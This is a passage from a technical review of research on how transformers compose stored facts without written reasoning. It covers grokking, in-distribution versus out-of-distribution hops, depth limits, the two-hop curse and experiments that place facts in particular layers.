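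Abramov and colleagues raised the ratio of composed to atomic facts to 6.25 by having a language model expand 200 atomic and 100 composed facts into 800 and 5,000 for questions that chain relations. Some of the added facts were false, but the researchers report that training still benefited. An 8-layer GPT-2-style network trained from scratch on this set reached 93 per cent on ID chains and 7 per cent on OOD chains. The higher ratio therefore helped with facts drawn from Wikipedia as it had with random symbols, and the gain was again largely limited to ID chains. The paper's headline scores of 95 to 100 per cent come from comparison questions, such as whether two places are in the same country. The data set, with only 800 atomic facts, is also far smaller than any real store of knowledge.

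The same split appears with ordinary sentences. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography stated single facts, such as the person's birthday and employer, and named one friend and one enemy. For one group, the training text also contained composed facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend. The researchers then trained the models further on questions about three quarters of that group and tested them on the remaining quarter and on people who had appeared only in single-fact biographies.

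With the best mix of training text, a GPT-2-sized model answered 76 per cent of two-hop questions about people from the composed group. For other people it answered 1 or 2 per cent, no better than chance, although it still answered 82 per cent of the single-fact questions about them. The researchers tried nine kinds of added text, and none raised two-hop accuracy for these people. Within the composed group, training on sentences that always named the bridge left two-hop accuracy at 2 per cent, while natural sentences that left it out raised it to 54 per cent. When the friend's name always comes before the friend's birthday, the model can learn to predict the birthday without learning to supply the name itself.

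*How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) reports that a network trained on symbols can learn to compose without being trained on separate atomic facts, although including them speeds up learning.

### Chains of three and four hops

In Karmim and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at chance even for the exposed people. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* examines what longer chains require. Its 12-layer GPT-2-style models read short sentences such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert" and answer questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The larger of the two artificial worlds has 20 relations and 500 people, divided into five tiers of 100. Each relation leads from one tier to the next, so a chain never loops back. All questions start from the bottom tier.

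After training on 20,000 of the 40,000 possible two-hop questions in this world, the models answered unseen ones almost perfectly. For longer chains, the researchers used training sets 2 to 100 times as large.

| Chain length | Possible questions | Smallest tested amount that gave over 80% accuracy | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hops | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 hops | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
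| 4 hops | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

Accuracy rose suddenly at each length. With 1 million four-hop questions the models scored 6 per cent, where guessing within the right tier gives 1 per cent, and with 2 million they scored 100 per cent. The researchers conclude that the data requirement grows exponentially with the number of hops. Their results show very steep growth, but they tested too few lengths (three) and too widely spaced amounts of data to establish the exact form of the curve. The data requirement grew in the same way for bigger models, up to 770 million parameters, and for a pretrained GPT-2.

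Longer chains require models to combine more facts, and they also multiply the possible sequences of relations, which reach 20⁴ = 160,000 per starting person at four hops. To test which makes the task hard, the researchers allowed only one relation at each of the first two hops of four-hop questions. The models still had to combine four facts, but the original 20,000 questions were enough. The number of questions needed rose rapidly as the researchers allowed more relations, so the main cause of the difficulty is the number of possible sequences.

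The number of facts to store does not by itself predict this. A network must store 1 million items to memorize 1 million four-hop questions. This world has only 10,000 atomic facts, so even a general circuit with a separate copy of all of them for each hop would store 40,000. Yet the models did not find such a circuit. They trained for at most 40,000 steps, so some might have grokked later, but a solution that needs much less storage can evidently still be hard to learn.

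An experiment with the order of training supports this reading. The researchers trained the models first on two-hop questions, then added three-hop questions, and then four-hop ones. Under this curriculum, 100,000 four-hop questions were enough for perfect accuracy. Including the 132,000 shorter questions, the total was 232,000, about a ninth of what the models needed without a curriculum. Mixing in the same shorter questions from the start gave only modest gains, so the benefit came from the order. Without a curriculum, a model has to build the whole chain of lookups at once, and the parts for the first three hops appeared together around step 17,000. With a curriculum, the lookup for the first hop forms early in the lowest layers, and the later stages build on it. The number of questions needed still grew with length, from 40,000 three-hop questions to 100,000 four-hop ones.

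Swapping in states from questions that differed in only one bridge gave evidence that these models take the hops in layer order. Changing the first bridge mattered most in layer 1, changing the second mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, and changing later ones mattered in higher layers. These effects all occurred at the last position of the prompt, whereas Wang and colleagues' network represents the bridge at the first relation. The difference probably comes from word order, since an English question names the person after the relations.

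If each hop takes up some layers, long chains need deep networks. The researchers varied the number of layers in models trained on the smaller world (250 people and 10 relations), with enough training data for a 12-layer model.

| Chain length | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hops | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 hops | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 hops | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

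They also prove that depth must grow in proportion to the number of hops k. If a transformer has L layers, H attention heads, d hidden units and p bits for each number, and if its attention pattern doesn't depend on the person in the question, then for some sets of relations

L ≥ k / (8pdH).

The proof treats the transformer as a channel from the relations, which come early in the question, to the name, which comes last. Information about the relations can reach the final positions only through the attention heads, which can carry a limited number of bits per layer. For a suitable pair of relations, the number of different functions made by chaining them k times grows exponentially with k, so the number of bits the heads must carry grows in proportion to k.

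The bound is extremely loose for real networks. With 768 hidden units, 12 heads and 16-bit numbers, it requires a second layer only for chains of more than a million hops. The depth experiment is better evidence that chains of three or four hops are already difficult for shallow models, but the researchers call it preliminary, and the 12-layer models had more layers than they needed.

### Grokking without the circuit, and the circuit without grokking

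Wang and colleagues tie grokking closely to the formation of the general circuit. He, Zhang and colleagues question that link in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (January 2026) and ask whether a network that has grokked is any better at using new facts.

Their experiments use Wang and colleagues' graph of 2,000 entities but a looped transformer, which makes OOD composition possible. They train at a ratio of 18, where even a standard transformer needs hardly any extra training to generalize ID, so they use "grokking" to mean late success on OOD chains, whereas Wang and colleagues use it for late success on ID chains. They find that the network follows the same reasoning path on ID questions before and after grokking. This result is therefore compatible with the earlier work, in which a network trained at a much lower ratio changed its path.

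Their network fitted the training data after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000, the logit lens began to show the right bridge for OOD questions, but the network settled into using those bridges to reach the answers only after about a million steps. They then trained a second network with additional questions that chained one OOD fact needed in the test with one ID fact, in both orders. After 300,000 steps, this network answered OOD test questions through the bridge, as the first had done after a million. They conclude that grokking gradually brings rarely practised facts into a reasoning path that already exists, and that enough composed examples make such long training unnecessary.

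However, the added questions change the task. Once a fact has appeared in a training chain, it is no longer OOD in the original sense, even if no training question chains two such facts. The experiment compares two ways to get the same circuit, and the faster one requires knowing in advance which facts the network will have to combine.

For a third network, the added questions used OOD facts only in the second hop. Its accuracy curve also looked like grokking, with OOD accuracy becoming high long after training accuracy had levelled off, but the logit lens did not show the right bridge in its middle layers. He and colleagues call this "fake grokking". The missing bridge is weak evidence by itself, but this network's handling of new facts gives the claim more support.

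To test that, the researchers trained each network further on 2,000 new atomic facts, which gave existing entities relations they had not had before. They mixed in 8,000 old atomic facts and the composed questions that follow from those, but no chains that used a new fact. The network with the general circuit could often use a new fact as the first hop immediately. For example, after learning who performed a song, it could name the performer's spouse, which it already knew. The fake-grokked network memorized the new facts but did not learn to combine them with old ones.

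Even the network with the general circuit failed when the new fact had to serve as the second hop. It identified the bridge correctly but could not retrieve the fact it had just learned about that entity. He and colleagues found that the network needed either another long phase of grokking or many more training examples combining the new facts with others before it could use new facts in the second hop.

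## Which hop fails out of distribution

The network trained by He and colleagues could use a new fact as the first hop of a chain but not as the second. Networks trained from scratch on Wang and colleagues' artificial world show the same pattern, although the original out-of-distribution test could not reveal it. Every question in that test combined two facts that the network had never used in a chain during training, so either hop could have caused the failure. Identifying the faulty hop requires questions that combine one such fact with one it had.

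### Four types of question

Suppose a network trains on six single facts and on two composed questions that use four of them.

| Single fact | Composed training question that uses it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| (Imagine, performer, John Lennon) | In what year was the performer of "Imagine" born? | ID |
| (John Lennon, birth year, 1940) | In what year was the performer of "Imagine" born? | ID |
| (Mind Games, performer, John Lennon) | Who is the spouse of the performer of "Mind Games"? | ID |
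| (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono) | Who is the spouse of the performer of "Mind Games"? | ID |
| (Watching the Wheels, performer, John Lennon) | none | OOD |
| (John Lennon, birthplace, Liverpool) | none | OOD |

These facts support four types of new question. Each type has a two-letter label that gives the first hop and then the second, with I for an ID fact and O for an OOD fact.

| Type | Test question | Answer |
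|---|---|---|
| II | Who is the spouse of the performer of "Imagine"? | Yoko Ono |
| OI | Who is the spouse of the performer of "Watching the Wheels"? | Yoko Ono |
| IO | Where was the performer of "Imagine" born? | Liverpool |
| OO | Where was the performer of "Watching the Wheels" born? | Liverpool |

The II question is new because its two facts were never paired in training, although each appeared with a different partner. Wang and colleagues' world has about 722,000 II chains, 38,000 each of OI and IO, and only 2,000 OO chains, the type their OOD test used.

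### What the network learns, in order

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, repeated Wang and colleagues' experiment with nearly the same set-up, but tested the network on 3,000 new questions of each type and kept training it for up to three weeks to catch late changes.

Training passed through three phases. The network first memorized the training data and then, after a delay, learned to answer II questions, as Wang and colleagues had described. Much later, it also learned to answer OI questions. It could work out that Lennon performed "Watching the Wheels" and go on to Yoko Ono, although no training chain had used the fact about that song. Its accuracy on IO and OO questions never rose.

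In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a similar network. After 3.5 million training steps, it answered over 80 per cent of OI questions and almost no IO or OO questions.

Ye and colleagues also tested three-hop questions, in a smaller world where 20 per cent of the facts were OOD. Seven of the eight question types included at least one OOD fact, and of these, only the type whose sole OOD fact was in the first hop improved substantially. A larger network, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, also learned to answer OI questions, but its accuracy on them fluctuated widely during training.

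### Keeping a fact out of the second hop

An OOD fact never appears as the first or second hop of a training question, so the four question types cannot show which omission causes the failure. To separate the two, Ye and colleagues kept some facts out of the second hop of every training question but allowed them in the first hop. For example, training might include "Where was the spouse of John Lennon born?", which starts from the fact about Lennon's marriage, but no question that identifies Lennon through a song and then asks for his spouse.

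The network consistently failed on the II questions that needed one of these facts in the second hop. Its accuracy on other questions did not change, even on those that used the same facts in the first hop. Ye and colleagues got the same result whether the training set contained only composed questions or also included all the atomic facts. The network had therefore stored each of these facts, but could use it only in the hop where it had appeared in the composed training questions.

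How often a fact appears as a second hop in training also matters. Each ID fact is the second hop in 7.2 training questions on average, but random sampling makes some appear more often than others. Early in the phase when the network was learning II questions, it did better on those whose second-hop fact had appeared more often in that position. This suggests that the network learns second hops fact by fact, since a general rule for the second hop would not be expected to fail on particular facts.

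### A bridge that is readable, and a bridge that works

A failure on an IO question could still begin in the first hop if the network did not represent the bridge. Ye and colleagues checked for this by applying the logit lens after layer 5 at the position of the first relation.

| Phase | New questions the network can answer | Bridge readable after an ID first hop | Bridge readable after an OOD first hop |
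|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | almost none | 92.1% | 67.7% |
| ID generalization | II | 98.8% | 81.3% |
| Cross-distribution generalization | II and OI | 99.9% | 99.8% |

The lens thus recovered the bridge in 92 per cent of ID cases before the network could compose anything. The figures for OOD first hops are more ambiguous, since the bridge became easier to read as the network learned OI questions. Ye and colleagues therefore also inserted the state into another question and let the remaining layers process it before reading out the result. In the middle phase, this method recovered the bridge from OOD first hops in 98.6 per cent of cases, although the network still failed OI questions.

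They then used a form of activation patching to test how the network uses the state. For example, they might take the state for Lennon from a question about "Imagine" and insert it into "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Born to Run'?" The patch succeeds only if the answer changes from Patti Scialfa to Yoko Ono. During memorization, patches almost never succeeded at any layer or position. They began to work once the network could generalize, mainly in the middle layers at the first relation. As in Wang and colleagues' network, the bridge was readable well before later layers used it.

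During training, the states for the same bridge become more similar. "Imagine" and "Mind Games" both lead to Lennon, but the network may represent him differently in each case. Ye and colleagues averaged the states that ID facts produce for each bridge, then measured how closely each state's direction matched the average's. The states from ID facts drew together as II accuracy rose. The states from OOD facts moved towards the same average later, as OI accuracy rose.

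This explains why the model can come to answer OI questions without any new training on the second hop. The upper layers have learned to retrieve Yoko Ono from the representation of Lennon that ID facts produce. "Watching the Wheels" initially produces a different representation, so the lookup fails. Once it produces the same one, the existing lookup works.

Zhang and colleagues tested this more directly by taking a composed question from the training set and replacing its bridge state with a state for the same entity from a different single fact. They also changed the second relation so that the network could not reuse an answer already present. The success rate rose together with II accuracy when the replacement came from an ID fact, and rose later, together with OI accuracy, when it came from an OOD fact. Replacing the state with random noise made the answers much worse, which confirms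 that the network was using that position.

The network needs similar representations, and it also has to learn the lookup that uses them. In the three-hop experiments and in the Qwen model, the ID states became similar early, while II accuracy rose gradually afterwards.

### Why OOD first hops come to match

The similarity arises partly because the state at "performer" is the same in a single-hop question and at the start of a composed one. This is also why the bridge is readable so early. Training on ID and OOD single facts therefore pushes the ID and OOD states towards the same readable format.

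Ye and colleagues removed all the ID single facts from training but kept the composed questions and the OOD single facts. OI accuracy then stayed near chance. In a run with the same kind of training data, the network could at first output some ID facts that had appeared only inside composed questions, so it was encoding their bridges in the usual readable format. It lost this ability as its II accuracy rose. It seems to have switched to an internal format that worked for the chains in training but was not used for the OOD facts, which probably explains the OI failure.

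The effect also depends on how many facts the network was trained to chain. With 80 per cent of the facts ID, the network learned OI questions, but with 50 or 30 per cent it did not, even though Ye and colleagues kept the ratio of composed to ID facts constant. They think well-connected facts also dominate real training text, but they did not measure this.

They call the success on OI questions illusory because it relies on representations shaped by the ID facts. This seems too harsh, because the network does start a chain from a fact it has never chained before, which is all the composition rule requires of the first hop. It is fair to call the ability fragile, since it disappears when fewer of the facts are ID.

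### The missing second copy

Wang and colleagues had already proposed an explanation for the second hop's failure. In the circuit they found, the second lookup needs its own copy of the fact in the upper layers. For (John Lennon, birthplace, Liverpool), that copy would be useful only for a question that reaches Lennon through another fact and then asks for his birthplace. The training set contains no such question, so training does not push the network to store the fact there.

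More training does not help, because copying the 2,000 OOD facts into the upper layers would not improve any training answer, and weight decay penalizes weights that bring no benefit.

Wang and colleagues also found that on OOD questions, the states after layer 5 held the correct bridge and the correct second relation, just as on ID questions. The network had therefore completed the first hop, and the upper layers received both inputs for the second. Wang and colleagues did not search the upper layers for stored facts, so the conclusion that these layers lack the second-hop fact is an inference from this result and the structure of the circuit.

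Later papers have adopted the explanation. *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls the problem "depth-local storage", meaning that a fact is available only at the depth where the network learned it. This explanation may also account for why first hops leave clearer traces than second hops in pretrained models. But results on questions with a year as the bridge suggest that pretrained models can fail in the first hop too.

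### Layers that only pass on an answer

Zhang and colleagues explain why training on a single fact never creates a second copy of it in the upper layers. For the single question "John Lennon, birthplace", the state at "birthplace" already holds Liverpool by layer 5, so the upper layers only have to convert that state into an output. In the composed question "Imagine, performer, birthplace", the state at "birthplace" holds only the relation at that depth. The upper layers have to collect Lennon from the previous position and retrieve his birthplace, which training on single facts never requires.

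Their first piece of evidence is a near-linear mapping. For each layer, they fitted a linear function that predicts the network's last hidden state at the relation from the state at that layer, and tested it on held-out examples. For single facts, the fit was almost perfect from layer 5 onwards, as expected if the upper layers only translate a finished answer. For composed questions, it was much worse at layer 5 and improved gradually in the layers above.

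The result for single facts is informative, but the contrast with composed questions is less informative than it seems. In Wang and colleagues' circuit, the state at the second relation after layer 5 does not depend on the song. If the same is true here, no function of that state, linear or not, could predict the answer, because the bridge is stored at a different position. A poor linear fit would then show only that the information has not yet reached the second relation.

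In a second, more convincing experiment, Zhang and colleagues blocked attention in three neighbouring layers at a time. For single facts, they blocked attention from the relation to the subject. Accuracy fell sharply when they did this in lower layers, but hardly changed when they did it in layers 6 to 8. For composed questions, they blocked attention from the second relation to the position that holds the bridge. This made almost no difference in the lower layers, but in layers 6 to 8 it reduced accuracy nearly to zero. The upper layers therefore look up facts when the network answers a composed question, but not when it answers a single-hop one.

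The upper layers perform the second lookup correctly on II and OI questions, so Zhang and colleagues' summary of the failure, that these layers learn mapping instead of reasoning, is wrong as a general description of them. Ye and colleagues' experiment with excluded second hops showed that the failure depends on the individual fact. Wang and colleagues' explanation is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' if the first identifies what is missing, a copy of the fact in the upper layers, and the second identifies why ordinary training on that fact does not supply it. Zhang and colleagues raised IO and OO accuracy by training the upper layers directly on the OOD facts, or by making both halves of the network share weights.

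### When the fact is available and the second hop still fails

The second hop can fail even when the stored fact is available to it. Fu and colleagues trained a looped transformer, which can use every stored fact in both passes, and tested it on chains among entities that had appeared only in single facts. It answered 8.3 per cent of these questions correctly, compared with 71.1 per cent of new questions about the entities it had practised on. The logit lens gave the correct bridge a probability of essentially 100 per cent in both groups, but the state carrying the bridge pointed in a rather different direction from the vector the network uses when the entity's name appears in the input (cosine similarity 0.27 for the OOD questions). The second lookup had learned most of its facts from names but received the bridge in another form. Ye and colleagues had found a similar mismatch on OI questions,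 where the fact was in place but the bridge did not yet match what the lookup had been trained on.

The training objective can also weaken the second hop. Most controlled experiments train a network to predict only the last token of each example, which is the answer, while language models train on every token. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared the two objectives in looped networks that give the second pass the bridge's input vector. With training on the answer alone, the most reliable design ended with an average accuracy of 99 per cent on OOD questions. With training on every token, its average peak was 78 per cent, and it ended at 49 per cent.

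During the decline, the networks still answered every single-hop question about the OOD entities correctly. In 17 of 18 runs with variants of the every-token objective, the first pass still identified the bridge for at least 86 per cent of OOD questions. When Zhang and Chen inserted the correct bridge by hand, accuracy rose by at most 18 percentage points. Most of the loss therefore occurred in the second hop, even though the networks had learned both facts and usually identified the bridge. Zhang and Chen do not know the cause. Their networks are small and their sentences follow one template, so the result suggests that ordinary language-model training may have the same problem but does not show how large it would be.

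### Why comparisons generalize

The same kind of network can use OOD facts when a task needs both of them in the lower layers. Wang and colleagues showed this with a comparison task. The input names an attribute and two entities, such as age, John Lennon and Yoko Ono, and the network must output the relation between them, here "younger". Their artificial world has 1,000 entities with 20 attributes each, and every attribute takes one of 20 ordered values. Ten per cent of the resulting 20,000 facts are OOD, meaning they appear in training individually but never in a comparison.

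The network again memorized first and generalized much later, but this time it also generalized to comparisons between OOD facts. The difference comes from the circuit, in which the lower layers retrieve Lennon's value at his position and Ono's value at hers. Neither lookup depends on the other's result, so both can use the copies that training on single facts has already placed in the lower layers. The upper layers then compare the two values and produce the label.

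With 20 possible values, the upper layers have to handle only 20 × 20 = 400 ordered pairs, which are the same for every entity, and the ID comparisons provide many examples of them. In composition, the upper layers instead need facts about particular entities, and the training set leaves out the ones that IO and OO questions require. Comparisons therefore succeed for much the same reason as OI questions, since the OOD fact is needed only in the layers that already store it.

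Wang and colleagues also built a harder version, in which the training set left out the OOD single facts but included comparisons between OOD and ID entities. If someone is older than one person whose age is known and younger than another, the possible values narrow, and each tested entity appeared in more than 50 facts on average. The network reached 99.3 per cent on comparisons between two OOD entities, where guessing would give 33.3 per cent. When the researchers prompted it for the missing values directly, it gave most of them correctly. Deriving an answer from the training facts takes several steps, but the network had done most of them during training and stored the results, so at test time it needed only two parallel lookups and a comparison.

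### The same limit in ordinary sentences

Artificial symbols might make the limit look stricter than it is in natural language, where the same fact can appear in many wordings. Karmim and colleagues tested this by dividing their 100,000 invented people into two groups of 50,000 and drawing every friend and enemy from the person's own group. Only one group appears in composed training text. Because the groups have no links between them, nobody in the held-out group is the start, bridge or end of a composed training sentence.

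A GPT-2-sized model trained without any composed text and then fine-tuned on single-hop questions answered 97 per cent of them correctly for the held-out group, but its two-hop accuracy was 1 per cent for both groups. Adding two-hop questions to the fine-tuning raised two-hop accuracy to 8 per cent for the first group and left the held-out group at 1 per cent. Models up to six times as large did no better on the held-out group.

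The nine kinds of added text differed in format (sentences or structured triples) and in whether composed examples left out the bridge ("Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford") or named it ("Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford"). For the exposed group, the table gives accuracy for people whose two-hop questions were left out of fine-tuning.

| Additional text about the exposed group | Two-hop, exposed | Two-hop, held out | Single-hop, held out |
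|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts as triples | 1% | 1% | 97% |
| Sentences, bridge left out | 54% | 1% | 75% |
| Sentences, bridge named | 2% | 2% | 89% |
| Triples, bridge left out | 71% | 1% | 40% |
| Triples, bridge named | 2% | 2% | 37% |
| Triples, both versions | 69% | 1% | 48% |
| Sentences, both versions | 68% | 1% | 79% |
| Sentences and triples, both versions | 76% | 1% | 82% |
| All of the above | 71% | 1% | 80% |

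A Llama-style network of the same size showed the same pattern, with at most 78 per cent for the exposed group and at most 2 per cent for the held-out group.

Several conditions also reduced the held-out group's single-hop accuracy, probably because composed text took up 70 per cent of each training batch and left less room for the biographies. Missing facts could therefore explain part of the two-hop failure. To rule this out, Karmim and colleagues counted only questions where the model answered each hop correctly on its own. On these questions, two-hop accuracy for held-out people was zero in all nine conditions, a compositionality gap of 100 per cent.

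For exposed people, the same calculation gave 44 to 60 per cent in the conditions that included text without the bridge. Oddly, these rates are lower than the overall scores. If the two measurements cover the same questions, the models sometimes answered a composed question correctly while getting one of its single hops wrong, which would suggest that they had learned associations between people and answers. Karmim and colleagues also suspect that the added text taught associations about particular people rather than a reusable way to combine facts.

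The experiment can't show which hop failed, because all its two-hop questions about held-out people are OO. The model might have failed on OI questions too, since half of the population was held out and Ye and colleagues' network learned OI questions only when a large majority of the facts were ID. Karmim and colleagues conclude that latent composition requires exposure to composed contexts in pretraining. Their evidence supports this for the nine formats they tried, but none of those formats put a held-out person's facts in the second-hop position. Venuto and Venuto put single facts in that position in a small symbolic world, and their network learned to answer OO questions without training on a chain of OOD facts.

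## The two-hop curse

The networks in the experiments on OOD facts knew only the symbols or invented people in their training data. A large pretrained model has read about millions of real entities, often in sentences that combine facts about them, so it might have learned a general way to chain facts that also works on new ones. *The Two-Hop Curse* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) tested this by fine-tuning models on invented facts. Separate documents stated that A leads to B and that B leads to C, and the models were then asked for C given A. They answered well when they could write B first and failed completely when they could not. The researchers called this failure the two-hop curse and suggested that it might be a fundamental limit of current models. In 2025 they reported an important exception, dropped the general claim and renamed the paper *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*.

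### How it differs from the reversal curse

The name echoes *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which all three researchers had worked on. The paper found that a model trained on "A is B" does not automatically learn "B is A". For example, a model that has read that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space may be unable to say who the first woman in space was. GPT-4 showed the same asymmetry on real facts, correctly answering 79 per cent of questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" but 33 per cent of reverse questions like "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?"

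The reversal curse affects questions that ask for a single fact in the opposite direction from the one in which the model learned it. "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" requires two facts, both in the direction the model learned them. Written reasoning helps with this question because once the model writes "John Lennon", the second hop is a question it can already answer. It doesn't help with the question about the first woman in space, which has no intermediate entity to write down. The model would have to think of Tereshkova first and then check whether she was the first woman in space.

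Balesni and colleagues suspected that the two failures have the same cause, because a transformer stores and retrieves information in only one direction, from its first layer to its last.

### Invented couples and their birthplaces

The main experiment used 693 invented cases, each linking a person to a spouse and the spouse to a city of birth. In one case Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in Showing. The odd names are single tokens in Llama 3, which simplified the measurements.

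For 450 of the cases, the training data contained both facts and the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), answered once with written reasoning and once directly. For the other 243, it contained only the two facts, and the two-hop questions were used as the test, so they are OO questions. Each item appeared in 30 wordings, which gives 450 × 4 × 30 + 243 × 2 × 30 = 68,580 training examples.

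Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o all went through this training. All four learned the single facts almost perfectly and answered most of the new two-hop questions when they could reason in writing, though GPT-4o did somewhat worse at this than GPT-4o mini. When they had to answer directly, all four scored no better than chance.

Accuracy alone could hide partial learning, since a model that always ranked the right city second would score zero. For the two open models, the researchers therefore also measured the loss, which is high when a model assigns an answer a low probability. Throughout training, the loss on the right city stayed nearly identical to the loss on a city drawn at random from the other test answers, so the models gave the right city no more weight than any other. Removing the two-hop examples from Llama's training data, or only those with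 written reasoning, made its written reasoning much worse and left its direct answers at chance.

The experiment was poorly suited to teaching the models a new circuit. They saw the data once, without weight decay, and with one composed fact for every two atomic facts, far below the ratios at which small transformers grok. It is a better test of whether pretraining had already taught the models a procedure for composing any two facts, and for facts of this kind it evidently had not.

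Balesni and colleagues also tested for the curse on real-world facts. They gave nine models, including Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, the questions that Biran and colleagues had collected, and counted only those where the model knew both hops. Without written reasoning, the models scored zero in more than half of the question categories. The researchers speculated that the models succeeded in the other categories because the facts had appeared together in pretraining. This is weak support for a general curse, because facts appearing together can hardly explain the success of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Yang and colleagues' country questions. In the revised paper, Balesni and colleagues tested 19 models on the real questions but moved the results to an appendix. They drew 1,500 questions per model across many categories, so some categories probably contained very few, and a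 zero in a small category means little.

### Two attempts to force the chain

A model can't chain two facts if it stores the second in an earlier layer than the first, but Balesni and colleagues argued that this can't be the whole explanation. If fine-tuning places each fact at a random depth, half of all pairs will have the first fact in the earlier layer, so a model limited only by layer order should answer about 50 per cent of two-hop questions. With two copies of each fact at random depths, the figure should rise to 83 per cent. The chain then fails only if both copies of the second fact are in earlier layers than both copies of the first, which happens in one of six arrangements.

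The argument depends on models storing facts at random depths. A model that stored single facts only in its lower layers, as Wang and colleagues' small networks did, would score zero.

The researchers therefore controlled which layers learned each set of facts. They taught Llama 3 8B the spouse facts while updating only layers 0 to 12, then the birthplace facts while updating only layers 12 to 24, and finally trained all layers on the two-hop questions. They ran the three stages twice so that later stages would not erase what earlier ones had taught. The loss on direct answers fell slightly but stayed close to chance.

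So storing the facts in the right order was not enough. The result has a weakness, though, because training in stages lowered the single-hop and written-reasoning scores even in a control run where every layer could change, and the model may not have retained all the facts it was supposed to combine.

The second attempt rewarded the model for working out the bridge. Alongside the usual loss, the researchers added a term that depends on the hidden state after layer 10, at the last token of the phrase that describes the bridge (the end of "Imagine" in a question about the spouse of its singer):

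L = L_LM + c × L_aux.

L_LM is the ordinary language-modelling loss, and c sets the weight of the auxiliary term, L_aux. In one version, L_aux is low when the logit lens decodes the bridge from that state. In the other, it is low when the state points in the same direction as the bridge's input embedding. Neither version raised direct accuracy above chance.

The extra term fell to zero on the training questions but not on new ones, so the model had learned to produce the bridges it was trained on but not to work out others. The intervention therefore never supplied the right bridge in layer 10 for the test questions. The failure shows that this training signal doesn't generalize, but not that a model with the right bridge there would still fail.

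### Facts that share a document or a prompt

Composition partly worked when the two facts appeared side by side in training. In one variant, Balesni and colleagues put both facts about a couple in the same document, for example "Russ is married to Hay. Hay was born in Showing." Llama 3 8B then answered some of the held-out two-hop questions directly. The researchers always put the marriage first because of the reversal curse. A language model learns to predict later text from earlier text, so it can learn to predict "Showing" from "Russ" only if the city comes after the name.

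That explanation also suggests a shortcut, in which a model trained on such documents links Russ to Showing without using Hay. The researchers tried to make this harder by inserting other material between the two facts. Details about the couple's height and hobbies made little difference. Facts about three other couples lowered accuracy to about 5 per cent, and facts about ten other couples lowered it to chance, although the loss on the correct city remained better than random.

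Even the better-than-random loss could come from association. If a document has four couples and four cities, a model that linked Russ equally to every city would pick the right one a quarter of the time without reasoning about spouses. Balesni and colleagues accepted this criticism in an online discussion of the paper and agreed that the same-document result probably doesn't count as true reasoning. Results also varied a lot between runs. A rerun of the three-couple version with a different random seed scored about 25 per cent, which association alone could produce.

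In the other variant, the researchers did no fine-tuning and put the facts about one target couple and ten others in the prompt, in random order. Llama 3 8B again answered some questions directly. Picking at random among the eleven cities would be correct about 9 per cent of the time. This task is easier because the model doesn't have to retrieve anything from its weights, and attention can find the sentence about Russ, then the one about Hay.

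This ability does not come automatically with pretraining. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters from scratch on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of filtered web text. Some were transformers, and others replaced attention with a running memory of fixed size. The two-hop test has seven short sentences. Three give people's birth years, three each say that another person was born in the same year as one of the first three, and the last asks for the birth year of one of the second three people. Guessing among the three years is right 33.3 per cent of the time.

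Every model stayed within 5 points of that rate except the 8-billion-parameter transformers, which reached about 50 per cent. If they followed the link in a share p of cases and guessed in the rest, then p + (1 − p)/3 = 0.5, so p is about 25 per cent. Most of this advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu spread the statements among 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text.

When the prompt gave five people's birth years and asked for one of them, every model trained on 1 trillion tokens scored at least 99.1 per cent. The models failed only when they had to go through a second person to find the answer. Two-hop answers remained unreliable when Allen-Zhu tried other attributes, such as cities and colleges, and models that mix attention with running memory.

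These base models were tested before any training on instructions or reasoning. Llama 3 8B Instruct had instruction training, and Meta pretrained the closely related Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 times as much text. Models can evidently learn to chain facts in their prompt later in training or at larger scale, since Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2 hop and 3 hop latent no CoT* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 could do so. But if a model pretrained on a trillion tokens can barely chain two sentences it has just read, it is less surprising that models of similar size fail to chain two facts from memory.

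### One invented fact and one real one

In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) had meanwhile tried a mixed design, in which the model learns one invented fact and must combine it with a real fact it already knows. They tested OLMo 7B with the invented fact as either the first or the second hop. In the first case, they taught the model that John Doe lives in Tokyo and asked which language people speak in John Doe's city. In the second, they taught it that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe and asked for the mayor of the city that contains the Senso-ji temple.

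They ranked the possible answers by the probability the model gave them and recorded the position of the correct one, where 0 means first place. Before fine-tuning, the average rank was between 9 and 9.5, which is what a random order of about 20 options would give. They also repeated the training with some layers frozen, so fine-tuning could not change those layers.

| Frozen layers | New first hop: the fact itself | New first hop: composed question | New second hop: the fact itself | New second hop: composed question |
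|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
| All 32 (no fine-tuning) | 9.20 | 9.25 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

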